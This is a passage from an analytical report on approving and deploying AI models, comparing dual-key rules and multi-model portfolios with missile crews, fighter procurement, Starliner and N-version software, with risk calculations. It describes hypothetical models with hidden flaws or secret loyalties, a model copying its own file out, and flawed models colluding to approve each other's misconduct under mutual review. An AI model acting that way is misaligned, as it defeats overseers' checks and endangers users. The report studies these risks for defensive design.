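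Designers at the weapons laboratories worked harder because a review was coming, which is the opposite of what Sagan warned about. The difference may be whether anyone can trace a mistake to the person who made it. A designer explains his own calculations to expert rivals, whereas a guard who relaxes on a quiet night leaves no sign of it. A dual-key rule could borrow from the laboratories by requiring each party to record its verdict and reasons before seeing the other's. This would discourage shirking and stop one party's opinion from swaying the other's. The parties should still talk afterwards, so that a tester's hunch on one side can reach the other before the final decision.

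### The two keys of a missile crew

The phrase "dual key" comes from nuclear weapons. In an American underground launch centre, two officers must turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A launch order arrives as a coded message, which both officers check against codes they keep under lock. This is meant to stop any one person, whether deranged, disloyal or mistaken, from firing a missile.

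The same protection would help in a consolidated project. A director with a secretly loyal model could not release it alone, and neither could an employee whom a foreign government had bribed. Two people are much less likely to be corrupt in the same way at the same time than one person is to be corrupt.

The comparison with launch officers fails for honest mistakes. The officers check whether the order is genuine, using codes kept in a safe. They do not judge whether it is wise, so if the president has misread the situation, both officers still turn their keys. The parties to an AI release have to judge whether the model is safe, and no code can tell them that. The air force also trains its officers to respond in exactly the same way, while a second reviewer of an AI model is useful only to the extent that they look for different things from the first.

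*Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes Sagan's description of the conflicting demands on the American military, whose nuclear weapons must always work when ordered and must never go off by accident or without authority. Requiring another key makes an accidental or unauthorised launch less likely, but it also makes an ordered launch more likely to fail. The military reduces this conflict by having several launch centres, so that losing one crew doesn't prevent a launch. This combines the two rules that Sah and Stiglitz compared, since everyone in a crew must agree but more than one crew can act. An AI project seldom has to deploy a model within minutes, so it can use stricter approval rules.

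Deploying a model also differs from launching a missile because the model stays in use. The second party could therefore approve it for a limited period, say three months, and look at records of real use before renewing its consent. Those records would give it outside evidence that no panel of reviewers can supply for itself. However, a model can do harm before anyone asks for approval, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face.

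## Does keeping several models in use limit the damage?

Keeping several models in use limits the damage if a flaw does harm only when all of them have it, but makes harm more likely if one flawed model can do the harm alone. The result also depends on who picks the models, because a selector whose standard favours a hidden flaw in the winner will favour it in the runners-up too.

### Three ways to use more than one model

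In the four-team project, the tests ruled out A and B. That leaves C, which stops following its users' limits in the third week of a job, and D, which has no important flaw. The directors could keep both, and there are three ways to do it.

They could have the models *check each other's work*. C does a job, D reviews each step, and the job stops if D flags a problem. This can catch C's flaw before it does harm, provided D has access to C's actions and detects that a limit is gone. The reviews use extra computing power, and D will sometimes stop work that was fine.

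The directors could *divide the work*, giving C to the hospitals and D to the power companies. Only the hospitals would then be exposed to C's flaw, though nothing would protect them from it. If long jobs kept going wrong at the hospitals but not at the power companies, the directors would have a reason to suspect the model. If they used only C, they might blame the jobs instead.

Or they could use C everywhere and *keep D in reserve*. This does nothing until somebody discovers the flaw, but then the project can switch to D. OpenAI had a fallback like this when GPT-4o began flattering people, and it restored the previous version in about a day.

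### One flawed model or all of them

Suppose a project uses three models, and each independently has a 30 per cent chance of containing a particular hidden flaw. The chances are:

- at least one has it: 1 − 0.7³ = 65.7 per cent
- at least two have it: 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6 per cent
- all three have it: 0.3³ = 2.7 per cent

With a single model, the risk is 30 per cent. A portfolio can therefore more than double the risk or cut it by a factor of eleven, depending on which of the three lines describes the harm.

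The first line applies if any flawed model can do serious harm on its own. Someone who wants instructions for a biological weapon will try all three models and use whichever one answers. A model can also copy its own file to an outside computer without help from the other two. The last line applies if the models check each other and any one of them can stop a job. The middle line applies if they vote instead, because two flawed models can outvote the sound one.

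Dividing the work is harder to judge. On average 30 per cent of the work goes to a flawed model, the same as with a single winner. But a flaw in a single winner affects all of the work, while with three models flaws affect all of it only 2.7 per cent of the time and part of it 63 per cent of the time. Dividing the work therefore reduces the expected damage if damage grows faster than the share of work affected. For example, a country can probably cope if a third of its hospitals lose their booking system, because the others can take some of the patients. If the first failure does most of the damage, dividing the work makes things worse.

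If half of each model's 30 per cent risk of a flaw comes from training data that all three share, the chance that at least one model is flawed falls to 53 per cent, and the chance that all three are flawed rises to 15 per cent.

### When one standard picks all three

The 2.7 per cent also assumes that the choice of models has nothing to do with the flaw. Suppose instead that eight teams compete, the directors keep the three highest scorers, and the hidden flaw raises the score so much that a flawed candidate always beats a clean one. All three chosen models then have the flaw whenever at least three of the eight candidates do. The chances of fewer are:

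- no flawed candidates: 0.7⁸ = 5.8 per cent
- exactly one: 8 × 0.3 × 0.7⁷ = 19.8 per cent
- exactly two: 28 × 0.3² × 0.7⁶ = 29.6 per cent

These add up to 55 per cent, so 45 per cent of the time the directors choose three models with the same flaw.

| How the directors get three models | At least one is flawed | All three are flawed | Average share of the work affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
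| Flaw has no effect on the score | 66% | 2.7% | 30% |
| Top three of eight, flawed candidates twice as likely to win each place | 79% | 7% | 41% |
| Top three of four, flawed candidates always win | 76% | 8% | 40% |
| Top three of eight, flawed candidates always win | 94% | 45% | 71% |

A portfolio loses much of its value when the standard strongly favours a flaw. It still beats a single winner, which would have the flaw 94 per cent of the time, but the directors would believe they had three chances of a sound model when they had little more than one. This is an extreme case. If flawed candidates are only twice as likely to win, the portfolio keeps most of its protection. Taking three models from four teams does less harm than taking three from eight, because the directors reject only one candidate and the standard has less influence on which models they keep.

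Keeping the runner-up in reserve gives limited protection, because if the winner of the eight-team contest has the favoured flaw, the runner-up has it too 79 per cent of the time. Once the flaw is found, however, the directors can test every losing candidate for it, and with eight independent teams at least one is almost certain to be free of it. Storing the losers' files costs very little, so a project has good reason to keep all of them. Testing the losers won't help if the flaw came from something all the teams shared. If half the risk comes from common training data, a flaw found in the winner will be in every other candidate half the time.

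The directors can avoid the problem by choosing each model by a different standard, for example one by its exam results, another by its performance on month-long jobs and a third by records of real use. They can also require the portfolio to include models trained by different methods. In *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014) worked out when such a requirement is worthwhile for a pair of programs that is safe as long as one of them is sound.

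Suppose one method produces a flawed model 10 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent. Requiring one model of each kind gives a 4 per cent chance that both are flawed. If two teams each toss a coin to pick a method, each has a 25 per cent chance of a flawed model, and the chance that both are flawed is 6.25 per cent. Leaving the choice to the teams works better only if each picks the better method more than two-thirds of the time. A director who doesn't know which method is better, and doubts that the teams know, should therefore require both. Compared with coin tosses, this lowers the chance that both models are flawed but slightly raises the chance that at least one is, from 44 to 46 per cent.

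### The Navy buys the losing fighter

The American lightweight fighter contest of the 1970s shows what happens when a second selector looks at the candidates. The Air Force's F-15 and the Navy's F-14 were so expensive that Congress told the Air Force to explore cheaper aircraft to fly alongside them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. General Dynamics built the YF-16 prototype and Northrop built the YF-17. On 13 January 1975 the Air Force chose the YF-16, and the YF-17 project ended, according to the Air Force Flight Test Center's *June 9, 1974*.

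To save money, Congress wanted the Navy to use the same design as the Air Force, the YF-16. A report accompanying the defence budget said that future funding would depend on the Navy's ability to produce a derivative of it. The Navy concluded that no version of the YF-16 would suit aircraft carriers, so it chose a design based on the YF-17, which became the F/A-18. The aerospace firm LTV protested that this was illegal, partly because the F-18 was not a derivative of the F-16, according to *NACF LTV Award Protest*. Congress's auditors rejected the protest in October 1975. They found that the budget report's wording did not bind the Navy, because Congress had not put it into the act.

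Senators were unhappy about the cost. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *F-18 Navy Air Combat Fighter* (1976) records a hearing later that month at which Daniel Inouye said that 800 F-18s would cost about $7.8 billion, against $6.3 billion for more of the aircraft the Navy already flew, and that this estimate did not allow for rising costs. He also objected that the F-18 was untested, since it was only a derivative of the YF-17 and did not yet exist. An AI project that adapted a losing model for a new use would face the same problem, because the adapted model would need its own tests.

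The F-16 and F/A-18 both stayed in service for decades. Air & Space Forces Magazine puts their combined production at more than 6,000 and calls them two of the most successful fighter programmes in history. The Navy could revive the losing design because it had its own budget and requirements and the power to choose differently. In a consolidated project, a health ministry with its own tests might similarly pick a model the directors had passed over, if the project allowed it.

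The case is little evidence about hidden flaws, since nobody had overlooked the needs of carriers. Barry Goldwater, a senator and pilot, told the hearing that an aircraft built to land on carriers must be about 10 per cent heavier. He thought it almost impossible to turn an Air Force fighter into a Navy one but possible to do the reverse, as the Air Force had done with the Navy's F-4. On that view, anyone designing one model for everybody should start with the most demanding user.

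### A second spacecraft brings the crew home

NASA's commercial crew programme pays for two different spacecraft to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, Boeing's Starliner and SpaceX's Dragon. Starliner took off on its first crewed flight on 5 June 2024 with Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams aboard, on a mission planned to last eight to 14 days. As it approached the station, some of its thrusters malfunctioned and it leaked helium.

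NASA and Boeing tested the thrusters for weeks but did not agree on the risk. On 24 August, NASA decided to send Starliner back without its crew because the uncertainty and lack of expert agreement did not meet its safety requirements, according to NASA (2024). Starliner landed safely in September. Wilmore and Williams came home in a Dragon in March 2025, about nine months after they left.

NASA didn't have to know exactly what was wrong with Starliner to decide against using it. A director who has a reserve model can likewise act on a tester's unease. But NASA also had to free two seats for the return by sending up two people on the Dragon flight instead of the planned four. An AI project could switch more easily, since the chips that ran C can usually run D, but the hospitals would still have to adapt their software and procedures to a model they had never used.

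The wish for two providers also did harm. In February 2026 NASA published an investigation of the Starliner flight, and its administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the agency had let that goal influence engineering and operational decisions. NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, which it had also used for the Columbia and Challenger disasters, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026). The investigation also criticised leaders for tolerating too much risk, and Isaacman said more than 30 launch attempts had led to schedule pressure and "decision fatigue", according to WLRN (2026). He said NASA still did not know the root cause of the thruster failures and would fly no more crews on Starliner until it did.

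Directors who have promised a portfolio of three could feel the same pressure to accept a doubtful third model. If each of four candidates has a 30 per cent chance of a *visible* flaw, there is only a 0.8 per cent chance that none will be clean, but a 35 per cent chance that fewer than three will be. With eight teams, the chance of having fewer than three clean candidates falls to about 1 per cent. A project with few teams should therefore treat the size of its portfolio as a maximum and leave places empty when too few candidates are good enough.

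### Several versions or one good one?

Money for a second model could instead be spent on improving the first. Software engineers have debated this choice since the 1990s. In *N-version design versus one good version*, Hatton (1997) concluded that running several versions of a program in parallel is more reliable than running one good version, and cost-effective in the long run, especially where failure is expensive.

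Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, examined an assumption behind this conclusion, that the advantage of running several versions grows as the individual versions improve. Using the 27 student programs from 1986, they found that a trio taking a majority vote failed on average 19 times less often than a single program. To imitate a better development process, they removed the worst programs one at a time and recalculated. The advantage fell to 7 times after four removals, then rose unevenly to 92 times after fifteen. Up to this point, the results support Hatton.

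They then did a similar calculation for an experiment in which researchers ran 20 programs on about 900,000 inputs each, under six sets of conditions that included simulated sensor failures. In the two conditions where programs failed most often, on 0.6 and 2.9 per cent of inputs, trios were 64 and 12 times as reliable as single programs. In the other four, where the average program failed less than once in 2,000 inputs, trios were only 2 to 5 times as reliable, which is the opposite of the trend in the first experiment. Littlewood and colleagues accept that neither experiment was designed to answer the question, but they conclude that the claim that several versions are always more cost-effective is "not trustworthy". The second trend is more worrying for an AI project, because exam studies suggest that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

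A 2001 review by Littlewood and colleagues explains why it is hard to compare the cost of building several versions of a program with the cost of improving one. A second version repeats all the coding, but engineers write the requirements only once and can test the versions against each other, so two versions may cost less than twice as much as one. But extra versions also need coordination and a mechanism for comparing their answers. Improving a single version gets harder over time, because testing finds the frequent faults first. Littlewood and colleagues found too little public data to say whether systems with several versions were more reliable than the same effort could have made them by other means. Airbus used different software versions in its flight controls. Boeing decided against them for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between its software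 and system engineers, and that communication helps catch mistakes in the requirements.

Variety also protects against an unusually bad version, a benefit that averages can hide. Popov and colleagues paired each of the nine 1986 programs from one university with each of the 18 from the other, and counted a pair as failing only if both programs failed on the same input. A pair was 64 times less likely than a single program to fail on one input, but only 10 times less likely to fail at least once in 10,000 inputs. Over an unlimited run, 22 per cent of pairs would eventually fail, against 78 per cent of single programs, which makes pairs about 3.5 times less likely to fail. This last advantage, the smallest of the three, is the most relevant to someone worried about one catastrophic failure at any time in a model's life.

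They also calculated what it would take to be 90 per cent sure of a system that will practically never fail. A single version needs a 90 per cent chance of being that good. If two teams work independently and one sound version is enough, each needs only a 68 per cent chance. By the same arithmetic, each of three teams needs 54 per cent, since 0.46³ is about 10 per cent. If three versions vote, each needs 80 per cent. But the teams share the same requirements, so a mistake in those can make every version fail. Using two versions also raises the risk of having nothing to deploy, because a regulator may insist on approving both.

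The comparison with N-version programming is not exact, because an AI project with rival teams has already paid to build several models. It still has to divide the effort of examining them. Suppose each model starts with a 30 per cent chance of having a particular hidden flaw, and a deployment authority can run only three long trials. Each trial has a 60 per cent chance of detecting the flaw if it is present, and the teams repair whatever the trials find.

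| Use of the three trials | At least one flawed model in use | At least two | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All on one model | 1.9% | – | – |
| One on each of three models | 32% | 4% | 0.2% |

One thoroughly examined model is safer than three lightly examined ones, even if the three vote, unless harm needs all three to fail. This depends on each trial having its own chance of finding the flaw. If the two extra trials merely repeat the first and miss whatever it missed, the single model has the flaw 12 per cent of the time. Three models that vote are then safer, at 4 per cent. A project should therefore keep examining one model while it can think of different ways to do so, and consider adding models when it runs out of new methods.

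### What else do extra models cost?

The computing power needed depends on how the models are used. Running three models on the same job takes about three times as much as running one. Dividing the work among them takes about as much as using a single model, and a reserve model uses very little while idle. But somebody has to keep every model up to date and check that it still works with the users' software.

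The models kept will also be worse on average than the winner. In the earlier bell-curve example, the best of four candidates averaged 0.73 standard deviations above the mean in true quality, and the top three averaged 0.24, so keeping three lowers average quality by about half a standard deviation. That matters less if the project can give each model the work it does best.

Using more models also means protecting more files, and a thief needs only one of them. If each model had an independent 5 per cent chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of losing at least one of three would be 14 per cent. Within a single project, the same guards and computer systems would probably protect all three, so the extra risk should be smaller than that, though more people would need access.

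The hardest risk to estimate is that flawed models will help each other. The calculations treat each model as failing by itself, but models that work together can exchange messages. A model with a hidden flaw could persuade a sound one that an unsafe step is acceptable. If two models share a flaw, one may approve the other's misconduct, and the directors will be reassured by the approval. Dividing the work with no contact between the models reduces this risk, but then they can't check each other's work. A secret loyalty is worse, because a director who can plant one in the winning model can probably plant it in the rest of the portfolio. The loyal models would then share a purpose as well as a flaw, and the portfolio would offer no protection.

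Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) see contact between different models as a benefit. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, they argue that varied teams of AI agents will make deeper discoveries than a single superintelligent agent, because such teams search more widely, keep unpopular ideas alive for longer, and let some members take risks while others stay careful. Their example of an unpopular idea is that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Research on it almost stopped after a 1954 study seemed to rule it out, but a few scientists kept at it and found decisive evidence in 1984.

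Their argument is about discovery, not accidents, but the ulcer example also applies to a project's losing teams. If the directors disband team D after C wins, nobody may be developing D's method when someone finds C's flaw. Singer and Garzino Demo add that variety lasts longest when the groups are partly separate. Chen and colleagues' agents, which could read one another's findings, lost their variety within about 20 proposals. A project that wants a useful portfolio next year may therefore have to keep funding some of this year's losing teams and limit how much they learn from the winner.
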